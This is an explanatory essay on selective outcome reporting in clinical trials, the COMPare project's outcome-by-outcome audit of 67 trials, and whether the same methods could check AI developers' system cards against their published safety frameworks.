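# Checking AI safety disclosures with the methods of clinical-trial outcome audits

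## Selective reporting, trial registries and AI safety reports

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, usually by assigning patients at random to the treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo. Researchers choose what to measure before the trial and what to publish after it. Selective reporting means publishing or withholding results depending on what they show, and it can mislead doctors even when every published number is correct. Over the past quarter-century, medicine has built a partial defence. Researchers enter each trial's plan in a trial registry, a public, time-stamped database that keeps earlier versions of every entry, so anyone can later compare the plan with the published paper. AI developers now publish somewhat similar documents, first describing how they will test their models for dangers and later reporting what they found. It is much less clear whether the same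 comparison works on these documents.

A small heart trial from 1980 clearly shows the harm a missing result can do. Cardiologists then believed that suppressing irregular heart rhythms after a heart attack would prevent deaths. A team in Nottingham gave patients either lorcainide, a drug that suppresses such rhythms, or a placebo. The drug reduced serious rhythm disturbances, the outcome the team had set out to measure, but 9 of the 48 patients on lorcainide died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. John Hampton, one of the cardiologists, described the trial in 2015 in the James Lind Library, an online collection on the history of testing treatments.

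The team put the difference down to chance. They had not pre-specified deaths as an outcome, in a dated record made before the study began, and under the rules of trials, then as now, an unplanned finding is only a hypothesis for the next study. *The Lancet* and two or three cardiology journals rejected the paper. The manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the team moved on to other work. The result appeared only in 1993, after the team had added "publication bias" to the title. By then a much larger trial had shown that similar drugs increased deaths. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* cites an estimate that, at the peak of their use in the late 1980s, these drugs caused tens of thousands of premature deaths a year in the United States alone. Hampton grants that nobody can know whether lorcainide caused the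 nine deaths, but thinks it likely, and believes the data would have strengthened the warnings that reviewers published in 1988 and 1989.

Outsiders could have learned from a registry that the Nottingham trial existed. But comparing its planned and published outcomes would not have flagged the deaths, because nobody had planned to count deaths as an outcome. Pre-specifying outcomes helps researchers avoid reading too much into chance findings, but in this trial it also gave them a respectable reason to ignore a real warning.

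Selective reporting can also affect published trials. The 2001 paper on Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant Paxil in adolescents, concluded that the drug was safe and effective for ages 12 to 18. Jon Jureidini, a researcher at the University of Adelaide, and colleagues later examined company documents released in litigation. In *Clinical Trials and Drug Promotion* (2008), they reported that the drug had failed on all eight measures of benefit specified in the protocol, the trial's detailed plan. A 2015 reanalysis called the drug "ineffective and unsafe" for that age group. The journal attached its first warning to the 2001 paper in September 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

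Jureidini and colleagues stress that the selective reporting was invisible without those internal documents. A public, dated plan would have let any reader find the mismatch in outcomes, but comparing the plan with the paper would not have revealed misclassified harms. *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System* recounts that the 2015 team also went back to the original case forms for about a third of the 275 participants and concluded that the first analysis had filed some harms under the wrong heading, for example "mood lability" where the team saw suicidality.

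### Outcomes and outcome switching

An outcome is something a trial measures to judge a treatment, such as deaths within a year. The primary outcome is the one the trial is mainly designed to test, and researchers use it to calculate how many patients they need. The others are secondary outcomes, which can include harms.

The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing up trials, breaks a complete outcome definition into five elements. In one of its examples, the domain is depression, the measurement is the total score on a standard rating scale called the MADRS, and the metric is each patient's change since the start of the trial. The method of aggregation is the proportion of patients whose score fell by at least half, and the time point is eight weeks after random assignment. If researchers leave any of these elements open, they can settle it after they have seen the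 data.

Outcome switching means leaving out, adding, promoting, demoting or redefining outcomes between the plan and the published report without saying so. Suppose the plan for an antidepressant trial names the outcome just described as primary and sleep quality at eight weeks as secondary. The five forms would then look like this:

| Form | In the plan | In the published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Sleep quality is a secondary outcome | No result for sleep quality |
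| Addition | No mention of anxiety | An anxiety score, presented as if planned |
| Promotion | Sleep quality is secondary | Sleep quality is the primary outcome |
| Demotion | Halved depression score is primary | Halved depression score is one of the secondary outcomes |
| Changed timing or measure | Halved depression score at eight weeks | Halved score at four weeks, or average fall in score at eight |

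Researchers draw these distinctions slightly differently. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, describe a five-type classification that covers only primary outcomes and treats changed timing as its own type. They list changes in definition, instrument and aggregation method separately.

Selective reporting is harmful because measuring many outcomes gives researchers many chances of a false positive. By convention, a result is statistically significant if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when the treatment does nothing. If a trial of a useless drug measures ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, so the chance is usually lower, but someone who can pick the primary outcome after seeing the results still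 has a good chance of picking a fluke. A reader who sees only the paper cannot tell that outcome from one chosen in advance.

Surveys find differences between planned and published outcomes in roughly a third of trials. Prieto and colleagues caution that a difference alone does not establish bias. An author may have forgotten a minor outcome, run out of space, or changed a measure for a good reason without recording the reason. "Discrepancy" is the neutral term for any undeclared difference between plan and report, whatever its cause.

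### How registration became expected

The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, still the best-known registry, in 2000. Registration remained largely voluntary, and the registries of the time held only a small share of trials. Researchers changed their behaviour when medical journals made registration a condition of publication. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), made up of the editors of eleven journals including *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced the policy in *Clinical Trial Registration*. The journals would consider a trial for publication only if its researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule covered trials starting after July 1, 2005, and trials already under way had until September 13 of that year to register.

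The editors wrote that results threatening financial interests were especially likely to stay hidden. They expected sponsors to object that registration would reveal their research plans to competitors, and answered that greater public confidence would make up for this disadvantage.

An entry had to define the primary and secondary outcomes. This requirement later made it possible to audit trials for missing outcomes, since a registry holding only titles and dates would reveal only missing trials. In May 2005 the same editors adopted a list of 20 required items drawn up at a World Health Organization meeting. The list also required the time of measurement, as in "blood pressure at 12 months" rather than "blood pressure". In *Update on Trials Registration*, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) complained that some companies had entered a drug's name as "investigational drug", which did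 not identify the drug. The editors said they would treat such entries as inadequate.

In 2007 the US Congress added a requirement to report results, generally within a year of a trial's completion, but compliance is poor. Whitten, in *Toward the publication of every clinical trial*, cites a January 2025 estimate that 76.8% of trials do not report within twelve months.

### The rule on declared changes

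Trials run for years, and researchers are allowed to change their plans when they have to. CONSORT, the standard that most journals recognise, is a checklist of what a trial report should contain. It was first published in 1996, and *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the 2010 version. Under item 10, authors should report important changes made after the trial began, "including any outcomes or analyses that were not prespecified, with reason".

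The 2010 checklist had a separate item for "any changes to trial outcomes", which clearly covered both dropped and new outcomes. The 2025 item explicitly mentions only unplanned additions, so it covers a dropped outcome only if the omission counts as an "important change". The accompanying explanation mostly resolves this by telling authors to report any change to the outcomes in the protocol and referring them to item 10, but an auditor using only the checklist could miss that guidance.

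The EQUATOR Network's *10. Changes to trial protocol* reproduces, as a model of how to report a change, an example from a heart trial published in *The Lancet* in 2001. The primary outcome was death from any cause. Partway through, the trial's monitoring board saw that fewer patients were dying than expected, so the trial could not reach the size it needed to give a clear answer. The board used a masked analysis, which hides which group received the drug. The steering committee then promoted a secondary outcome, death or admission to hospital for heart trouble, to equal rank with the first. The authors disclosed the change, explained it, and made clear that it did not depend on which group was doing better. The same change would deserve far more suspicion if someone had already compared the groups, so authors should give the timing of a change as well as the reason.

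Outcome audits look for undeclared changes to a trial's planned outcomes, so they count a declared change as correct reporting. One example is the COMPare project, which checked trials in leading journals one outcome at a time.

### Evaluations, safety frameworks and system cards

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangers, usually before release. These tests, called evaluations, examine a model's dangerous abilities, its behaviour or the strength of its safeguards. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic studied how much access to the model helped novices with tasks relevant to biological weapons, how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions. The results depend partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do through better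 prompts, tools or further training. If testers put in too little effort, a capable model can look harmless.

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangers it will test for, when it will test, and how it will respond to given results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Most began as voluntary promises, though California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry in OpenAI's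 framework if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Nine frameworks also cover the timing or frequency of evaluations, and seven address elicitation.

Developers publish the results in a system card, the safety report for a particular model (some developers call it a model card). A typical card describes the evaluations, gives scores or summaries, and states whether the developer thinks the model has crossed a threshold.

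The developer writes both documents and usually runs most of the tests, although outside evaluators take part in some. It also has a financial interest in the results. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, so a "High" result can require extra work and delay the launch, while a lower result allows the product to ship. Customers and regulators also read the cards.

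Drug companies are in a comparable position. A review of 75 studies, cited in the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, found that industry-funded research reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other research. That figure can't be used to estimate the size of any such effect in AI or to infer a particular company's motives, but it does explain why medical researchers are expected to put their plans on record before the results come in. A drug trial also has more checks than an AI safety report. An ethics committee approves the trial, someone other than the sponsor runs the registry, and a journal's editors can refuse the paper.

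Like a trial's plan, the frameworks are public and dated, and they name dangers in advance. But a registry entry describes one trial, down to the week of measurement, while a framework covers every model the company will build while it is in force. OpenAI's biology threshold specifies something like an outcome's domain, but not which test will measure it or what score would count. Some of this looseness is deliberate. Microsoft says in its framework that it uses qualitative thresholds because they are flexible, whereas xAI and Magic, a developer of coding models, rely more on numerical benchmarks. All twelve companies also provide for revising their frameworks. Can an outsider compare a system card with a framework, as an auditor compares a trial's report with its plan, closely enough to notice when a promised result is missing or has changed?

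## How the COMPare project checked trials outcome by outcome

In late 2015 a team at the University of Oxford began the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine Outcome Monitoring Project (COMPare), which checked every new trial in five leading medical journals against its plan, one outcome at a time. Earlier researchers had measured how common discrepancies were but, unlike COMPare, had not shared their coding of individual trials and outcomes. The shared coding let anyone retrace COMPare's audit, and some of the editors and researchers it criticised did so. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) describe the method and results in *COMPare*.

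COMPare checked trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*, all of which were on CONSORT's public list of journals that endorse its reporting checklist. The team included every randomised trial these journals published from 19 October to 30 November 2015, 67 in all, so that nobody could pick out trials that already looked suspicious. Six weeks of trials was also about as much as the team could manage. According to COMPare's *FAQ*, five unpaid medical students did most of the coding. The team sent the journal a correction letter about each trial with discrepancies, but the journals published fewer than half of them.

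### Choosing the plan to check against

A trial often has more than one version of its plan, because its researchers may write a protocol, enter a summary in a registry and later revise both. COMPare's coders used the trial's start date to choose between versions. They looked first for a protocol dated before the start, or a later one with a change log that let them work out the original outcomes. Failing that, they used the registry's archive to find the last version of the entry from before the start. If there was no such version either, they treated every outcome in the paper as not pre-specified.

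Suppose researchers registered a trial in January 2012, started it that March, published a protocol in 2013 and edited the registry entry in 2014. The coders would compare the paper with the January 2012 entry. If the paper's outcomes differed from that entry but matched the edited one now on the registry, and the authors did not mention the edit, the coders would count the difference as a discrepancy.

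The fallback to registries mattered a great deal, because only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the start.

### Filling in the coding sheet

One researcher collected the paper, its appendices, the registry entry and any protocol, and listed every pre-specified outcome on a sheet. The same researcher then read the paper and appendices in full, marking which of these outcomes appeared and whether any had moved between primary and secondary. An outcome could count as reported even if it appeared under another name or in running text. The sheet also listed outcomes that were in the paper but not in the plan, unless the authors had flagged them as new.

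A second researcher checked the sheet. Then, at a meeting that usually lasted two hours or more, one of three senior academics repeated the whole extraction, so at least three people looked at each outcome. If an outcome still seemed missing, the team searched the paper for key terms and went through all the results tables again.

The coders counted declared changes as correct reporting, whatever reason the authors gave. When authors wrote that a result would appear in a later paper, the coders excluded that outcome from the count. They did not comment on anyone's motives. These rules narrowed what the audit could find but made its findings much easier to check, because careful readers will seldom disagree about whether authors gave a reason, even if they may disagree about whether it is a good one.

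The team posted every sheet on its website. According to COMPare's *Methods* page, each trial also had a row in a public table with two main figures: the share of pre-specified outcomes correctly reported, which should be 100%, and the number of undeclared new outcomes, which should be zero.

### One trial, line by line

In *Lessons in Outcome Switching* (2016), Aaron Dale, one of the student coders, gave a full walk-through of ERASE, a trial published in *JAMA*. The trial tested supervised exercise and a procedure to reopen leg arteries in people whose poor circulation made walking painful. Dale began with the dates. The paper linked to a protocol from 2009, before the trial started on 17 May 2010, so it was easy to choose which plan to compare the paper with.

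The primary measure was the greatest distance a patient could walk, at 1, 6 and 12 months. The coders counted each time point as a separate outcome, which made three primary outcomes, and they found all three in the paper. They counted the secondary outcomes in the same way:

| Secondary outcomes in the 2009 protocol | Planned | Reported | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-5D, a quality-of-life scale | 3 | 0 | 3 |
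| "Rating Scale", a similar measure | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| SF-36 health survey: physical functioning, physical role and social functioning | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| VascuQoL, another quality-of-life score | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Pain-free walking distance | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Ankle-brachial index (a blood-pressure ratio), at rest and after exercise | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Clinical success | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cardiovascular risk score | 2 | 0 | 2 |
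| Medication use | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Adverse events | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **37** | **21** | **16** |

The protocol also listed costs. The authors wrote in the paper that they would publish these elsewhere, so the coders removed costs from the total.

The new outcomes came from the SF-36, a survey with eight parts. The researchers had planned to use three of them, but in the paper they reported only two of those, leaving out social functioning. They also added bodily pain and general health, each at three time points, which made six undeclared new outcomes. A reader of the paper would see results for four parts of a well-known survey and have no reason to suspect that the plan had included a fifth.

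Dale calls this a simple process, and most of it is, but the coders had to make some judgements. The authors mentioned some adverse events in the text, but the coders decided that these mentions fell short of what the protocol specified. The authors also gave rates of "technical success", which the coders did not accept as the "clinical success" defined in the protocol. If the coders had accepted the adverse events, the score would have been 24 of 37.

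The rule on time points has a larger effect on the counts. Counting each measure once, and adverse events as a single measure, would give 7 of 13 secondary outcomes reported. The number missing would fall from 16 to 6, which sounds much better, even though the share reported would barely change, from 57% to 54%.

### Results across the five journals

| | *Annals* | *BMJ* | *JAMA* | *Lancet* | NEJM | All |
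|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 5 | 3 | 13 | 24 | 22 | 67 |
| Trials with a public protocol from before the start | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 19 | 29 |
| Primary outcomes correctly reported | 4 of 9 | 1 of 4 | 18 of 22 | 24 of 34 | 27 of 28 | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| Secondary outcomes correctly reported | 15 of 49 | 26 of 36 | 78 of 111 | 141 of 218 | 190 of 404 | 450 of 818 (55%) |
| Undeclared new outcomes | 32 | 25 | 53 | 192 | 63 | 365 |
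| Trials with any discrepancy | 5 | 2 | 11 | 20 | 20 | 58 (87%) |

Of the 23 primary outcomes that authors did not report correctly, 4 appeared in the paper as secondary outcomes and 19 did not appear at all. Authors often added new outcomes and declared only about one in seven of them.

A trial counts toward the 87% if its report left out even one secondary outcome at one time point. Only 13 trials (19%) had a primary outcome missing altogether, which is much more serious.

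The differences between journals also need care, because the *BMJ* figures come from only three trials. The share of primary outcomes correctly reported ran from 25% in the *BMJ* to 96% in *NEJM*, but the *BMJ* trials had only four primary outcomes between them. The *BMJ* also had the highest average number of undeclared new outcomes, 8.3 per trial, but one trial accounts for 21 of the 25. In a companion paper on researchers' replies, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) explain that this trial's researchers reported depression and anxiety scores at a series of time points, none of which they had specified before the trial began, and each one counted separately.

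NEJM trials did best on primary outcomes but reported fewer than half of their secondary ones. They had planned about 18 secondary outcomes per trial, compared with 9 in *The Lancet*. One likely reason is that most NEJM trials had a full protocol available, while most *Lancet* trials had only a registry entry, which tends to be shorter. If so, a vague plan can make a trial look better reported than it is, because it gives an auditor fewer outcomes to find missing than a detailed plan would. NEJM trials also supplied half of the secondary outcomes in the sample. Without them, the overall share correctly reported would be 63% instead of 55%.

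### Errors, workload and COMPare's own plan

The coders recorded 756 discrepancies: 23 primary outcomes, 368 secondary outcomes and 365 undeclared additions. Outsiders pointed out two mistakes, an error rate of 0.26%. Both times, the coders had marked an outcome as missing when the authors had reported it in the running text in different words.

The true rate is probably higher. Researchers had most reason to check the coding when a journal published a letter about their trial, which happened for only 23 of the 58. They also had little reason to point out discrepancies the coders had missed. In one NEJM trial, the COMPare team itself found more misreporting after the deadline for letters had passed.

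Some counts also changed between the early reports and the final paper. In a February 2016 blog post, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues counted 32 primary outcomes across 23 NEJM trials, but the final table has 28 across 22. For *JAMA*, COMPare (2016) first gave 17 correctly reported primary outcomes, and the final figure is 18. These changes are small and may come from rechecking or from a trial leaving the NEJM group. Even if the error rate were ten times the published one, more than 700 discrepancies would remain.

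Each trial took between one and seven hours to assess. Hardly any doctor will spend an afternoon doing this before reading a paper, although an NEJM editor had told the team, correctly in principle, that any interested reader could compare the documents and see the discrepancies. COMPare had intended to keep monitoring the journals after the first six weeks but gave up, partly because of the workload and partly because the journals were rejecting most of its letters. Goldacre and colleagues think journals could do the same check with less work, because an editor who spots an apparent gap can simply ask the authors, whereas COMPare had to be almost certain before it wrote to anyone.

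COMPare also departed from its own plan by adding two outcomes at the end of the study. The first was the number of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome, which the team needed for comparison with earlier research. The second was the number of trials with a publicly available protocol from before the trial began, which the team added because some editors had said protocols were more reliable than registries. The team declared both additions and gave these reasons, so under its own rule the additions count as correct reporting.

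A strict coder might still find a discrepancy between the COMPare team's plan and its results. The team's planned primary outcomes include the proportion of reported outcomes that were new and undeclared, but the results section gives the number of such outcomes and the average per trial instead. Readers can calculate the proportion, about 38%, from the other figures, so no information is lost. But the example shows how easily a small change of metric can go unnoticed, even by people looking for such changes.

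The team also revised its instructions for coders during the project. In March 2016 a reader of its blog, Jackie Marchington, asked it to date those revisions to show which replies might have prompted them. The team attached the August 2016 version of the instructions to the final paper.

### Objections to the coding

The editors of *Annals*, who published the longest critique, argued that COMPare assumed researchers could design a trial perfectly from the outset and treated every later change as bad science. They wrote that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor ones and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre (2016), in *Where does Annals of Internal Medicine stand on outcome switching?*, replies that COMPare accepts any change that the authors declare. This seems a sufficient answer, because authors could explain in a sentence any of the editors'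 examples of good reasons for a change, such as too few events, trouble collecting data or requests from peer reviewers.

The editors had a stronger argument about the choice of document. Registry entries, they wrote, are often outdated, vague or wrong, so *Annals* relied mainly on protocols. COMPare preferred protocols too, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a publicly available protocol dated before the trial began. In one of the five papers, the protocol was listed as available on request, but when COMPare asked for it, the company Gilead Sciences replied that it was confidential. Editors may be able to check a paper against a confidential protocol, but nobody else can verify that check.

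The researchers who ran ATLAS, a trial of acupuncture and Alexander technique lessons for chronic neck pain, registered a neck pain score at 3, 6 and 12 months as their primary outcome. More than a year after the trial began, they published a protocol that made the 12-month score the main one, and they presented it that way in *Annals*. COMPare counted the three scores as separate primary outcomes and judged that only one was correctly reported. Hugh MacPherson, the lead author, replied that the team had chosen the 12-month score before analysing the main results, to avoid cherry-picking.

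Drysdale (2016), in *Post-hoc “pre-specification” and undeclared deferral of results*, maintains that a plan made after a trial starts is not pre-specified. MacPherson has a point about the risk of bias, since researchers who have not seen any results cannot pick the time point that makes the treatment look best. But a reader of the paper could not have known that the researchers chose the time point before seeing results, or that they had made a choice at all. COMPare's complaint was about this missing explanation, and MacPherson's reply does not really answer it. MacPherson also said that the missing secondary outcomes would appear in later papers. Drysdale had no objection to that, provided the authors had told readers so in the first one.

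Vague plans caused a different problem. For a trial of moderate drinking in people with type 2 diabetes, the researchers had registered "glycaemic control", meaning control of blood sugar, as a primary outcome without specifying a test. COMPare took it to mean HbA1c, a standard measure of average blood sugar over several months. The paper reported HbA1c as a secondary outcome, with no statistically significant change. Its primary outcomes included fasting glucose and an estimate of insulin resistance, both of which changed significantly. The *Annals* editors said the researchers had simply interpreted the term differently.

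Goldacre argues that HbA1c was the most credible reading of the registered wording. That is probably right, but it was still the coders' interpretation, and the wording did not confirm it. Goldacre and colleagues suggest that when a plan is too imprecise to check, the trial's paper should include a note that the outcomes were "inadequately pre-specified", which is safer for an auditor than guessing what the plan meant.

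Researchers also objected to the counting of time points. Those who ran the *BMJ* trial with 21 new outcomes said that this exaggerated the scale of outcome switching. It certainly can, as the ERASE figures suggest, and that matters when quoting COMPare's totals. But ignoring time points would be worse. In one hepatitis C trial, a planned outcome was whether the virus was still undetectable four weeks after treatment ended. NEJM's editors insisted that the paper reported it, and pointed to a table with results for "week 4". Those results came from the fourth week of treatment, when patients were still taking the drug.

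Editors and researchers also said many of the discrepancies did not matter. *NEJM*'s editors wrote that they found no "clinically meaningful" differences in several of the trials. *JAMA*'s editors wrote that they would not ordinarily consider letters that only pointed out unpublished secondary outcomes. One research team said none of its missing outcomes were "key" secondary endpoints. Another complained that COMPare was catching people who had made only small omissions when they registered their trials.

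The COMPare team answers that CONSORT makes no exception for unimportant outcomes, and that tolerating harmless omissions makes harmful ones easier to hide. The team grants that most authors are probably not trying to mislead anyone. Some discrepancies are plainly accidents. The researchers on one *Lancet* trial replied that they had left an outcome out of their analysis plan by mistake, and corrected the record. Goldacre and colleagues report in the companion paper that only eight of 58 trial teams, including this one, clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy.

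Critics correctly note that COMPare gave a missing survey score the same weight as a missing death rate, so its totals don't show how many of the 58 papers had misleading conclusions. COMPare chose a narrower question whose answer outsiders could check, because ranking the omissions by importance would have required a disputable clinical opinion on each of several hundred outcomes.

### What the audit depended on

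The coders could answer that smaller question only because medical trials have definite start dates and registries keep old versions of their entries. With these records, they could usually establish what the researchers had committed to before the trial began. For one trial, however, the team found three different sets of outcomes, in two registries and a protocol, all from about the same time. When that happens, authors can match their results to whichever plan suits them, and an auditor has no good way of choosing between the plans.

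The outcomes also had to be countable. The ERASE researchers had named a measure and a time for nearly every outcome, so Dale could list 37 secondary outcomes and show that 16 of them were missing. An entry like "glycaemic control" gives neither a measure nor a time, so nobody could do the same count with a list of such entries.

The COMPare team judged trials against CONSORT, a standard it had not invented. The coders only had to persuade an editor that an omission broke guidance the journal publicly endorsed, not that it was harmful. NEJM's editors replied that they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. Their reply did not change the discrepancies in NEJM's trials, but it made it harder to say whose rule the authors had broken.

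Finally, the coders counted a result as missing if it was absent from the trial's main paper, unless the authors said there that more results would follow. Without a rule like this, researchers could describe any unreported outcome as forthcoming indefinitely.

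## How common outcome switching is and how it biases results

Dozens of other teams have audited trials in less detail than COMPare but across far more of medicine. Most checked only primary outcomes. On average, they found a change in about a third of trials, though their results vary widely.

A 2009 audit covered cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology trials in leading journals. The auditors compared outcomes only for the 147 trials that were registered before they ended and had a clearly stated primary outcome. Prieto and colleagues report that 46 of the 147 papers (31%) had a different primary outcome from the one registered. Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015) gathered 27 audits, including that one, in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*. The median rate was also 31%, but the middle half of the audits ranged from 17% to 45%, and one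 audit found no differences in 66 trials.

The largest pooled estimate comes from *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), which combines 70 audits of 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical. It puts the average discrepancy rate between 29% and 37% for primary outcomes and between 50% and 75% for secondary outcomes. For primary outcomes, the result of one further audit would probably fall between 10% and 68% (the paper's prediction interval), so the average is a poor guide to any particular field or journal.

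Four recent audits found changes to the primary outcome in 23% to 49% of trials. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) found them in 33% of a random sample of trials published from 2011 to 2015, with no restriction on disease or journal. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* (Kapp, Esmail and colleagues, 2022) found them in 49% of drug trials from the first 17 months of the pandemic. The rate was 26.7% for gastroenterology and liver trials in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (Shang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) and 23% for colorectal cancer trials in *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* (Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud, 2022).

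Unlike COMPare, most audits count declared and undeclared changes together, but excluding the declared ones would not lower the rates much. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* estimates that 4% to 19% of studies with a changed outcome disclose a change. In the COVID-19 sample, 104 of 212 trials changed an outcome and 16 of those disclosed a change, so counting only undeclared changes lowers the rate from 49% to 42%. None of the colorectal cancer papers with a changed outcome mentioned the change, and none of the gastroenterology papers explained it.

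### Why the rates differ

The four teams compared papers with different versions of the plan and treated vague plans differently:

| Audit | Version of the registry entry | Vague primary outcomes | Trials with a changed primary outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Original, if made before the trial ended | Trial excluded | 130 of 389 (33%) |
| Kapp and colleagues | Last one before the trial began, where available | If no time point was given, only the variable compared | 104 of 212 (49%) |
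| Shang and colleagues | Original, even if made late | Trial excluded | 76 of 285 (27%) |
| Pellat and colleagues | Original where available, even if made late | Not counted as a change if the entry was merely vaguer than the paper | 23 of 101 (23%) |

The measured rate may depend heavily on which version of the registry entry auditors use. Jones and colleagues found a median rate of 41% in six audits that used outcomes registered before the trial began, but only 26% in 18 audits that used whatever the registry displayed when the auditors looked. They suggest that researchers often edit the entry afterwards to match the paper, which would hide the change from anyone who reads only the current version. This is plausible, but the larger 2023 analysis gives it only weak support. In that analysis, the version alone did not explain the differences between audits. When the analysts accounted for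 other features of the audits, they found a difference in the same direction, but it could easily have been due to chance. More than a third of the audits did not report which version they had used.

Using the original registry entry can produce the opposite error. Researchers who change an outcome and update the registry before enrolling anyone have still pre-specified it, but an auditor who looks only at the first version will count the change as outcome switching. COMPare avoided both errors by using the last version from before the trial started.

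Some audits have used full protocols instead. *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (2004), an early Danish study, used protocols that ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. An older review that Jones and colleagues cite found differences in 33% to 67% of trials in three audits based on protocols, and in 18% to 31% in three based on registries. With only three audits of each kind, the gap may be due to differences between the trials as much as to the type of document used.

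Auditors also disagree about what counts as a change, especially when the outcome stays the same but the time of measurement moves. Timing changes made up 32 of the 76 changes in the gastroenterology audit, and excluding them would lower the rate from 27% to roughly 15%. Among the audits that Jones and colleagues collected, one found timing changes in 38 of 79 pain trials, while the 2009 audit found them in only 4 of 147 trials. Pain researchers may move their time points more often, or the auditors of the pain trials may have been stricter.

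Vague registry entries are a harder problem. In the audits that reported it, a median of 15% of entries had an undefined or unclear primary outcome, and in one audit the figure was 48%. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* uses a stricter test, which requires both the method and the time of measurement. Only 71 of 162 registered primary outcomes (44%) passed. If auditors exclude trials with vague entries, their switching rate describes only the researchers who registered carefully. If they count vague entries as matching the published outcomes, they may miss details that researchers settled later. Chen and colleagues excluded 170 of 559 published trials because the researchers had not registered the trial, had registered it after it ended, or had given no clear primary outcome.

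The way auditors find trials may also affect the rate they report. The median was 32% when they started from published papers and looked for the registry entries, and 18% when they started from the registry and looked for papers. Auditors have found undeclared changes to primary outcomes in many specialties and under many different rules, so such changes are clearly common. But the percentage depends too much on those rules for anyone to conclude, for example, that COVID-19 researchers were twice as careless as cancer researchers.

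### What choosing afterwards does to a result

Changing an outcome causes bias when researchers choose the new one after seeing the results. Trials in COMPare's sample pre-specified nearly 14 outcomes each on average. If a useless drug is tested on 13 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%, compared with 40% for ten outcomes.

Half of these flukes would make the drug look harmful. If we count only results in the drug's favour, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of a fluke, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.975¹³, about 28%. Researchers who picked the primary outcome afterwards could report a benefit for more than a quarter of useless drugs, instead of the usual one in 40. The chance is lower if the outcomes overlap, and would be only 2.5% if all 13 amounted to the same measurement.

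Redefining a single outcome gives researchers a similar choice of results. Prieto and colleagues describe a 2018 reanalysis of one trial in which researchers tried eight definitions of bleeding. They expressed each result as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of bleeding in the two groups. A value of 1 means no difference, and lower values here meant less bleeding with treatment. The odds ratio ranged from 0.23, a very large benefit, to 0.94, almost none. The p-value, which must fall below 0.05 for a result to count as significant, ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. The reanalysis showed how much the original researchers could have changed the result without changing the outcome's name, but it did not show that they had picked a convenient definition.

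### Whether changes favour significant results

Auditors have tried to find out whether researchers use this freedom to get better results. In the 2009 audit, 19 of the 23 changes that auditors could assess (83%) favoured statistically significant results. They could not assess the other 23 changes, which is often a problem in these audits because a paper may give no result for a dropped outcome. Later figures are lower. Jones and colleagues found a median of 50% across eight audits, and the pooled 2023 estimate is 49% to 66%. The figure was 57% (32 of 56) in gastroenterology and 38% (6 of 16) in colorectal cancer.

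The scoring rules mean that these percentages can't be compared with 50%, as if each change were equally likely to go either way. Pellat and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both count a change as favouring significance if the paper gains a significant primary outcome or loses a non-significant one. Taken literally, this includes replacing one significant outcome with another, even though the trial looks no more successful than before. Shang and colleagues also reason that an omitted outcome may well have been non-significant because publication bias is well known, so for those cases their audit partly assumes the bias it is meant to measure.

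Better evidence comes from research that looks at all of a trial's outcomes, including the unchanged ones. Prieto and colleagues cite work in which the odds of complete reporting were 2.2 to 4.7 times higher for significant outcomes than for non-significant ones. They also describe a 2025 study of 287 trials in which significant outcomes were more than three times as likely to be reported. Another study, of 82 stroke trials, linked negative findings with omitted or demoted outcomes and positive findings with added or promoted ones. Forgetfulness or lack of space alone is unlikely to explain these patterns, although the results don't show why any particular outcome is missing.

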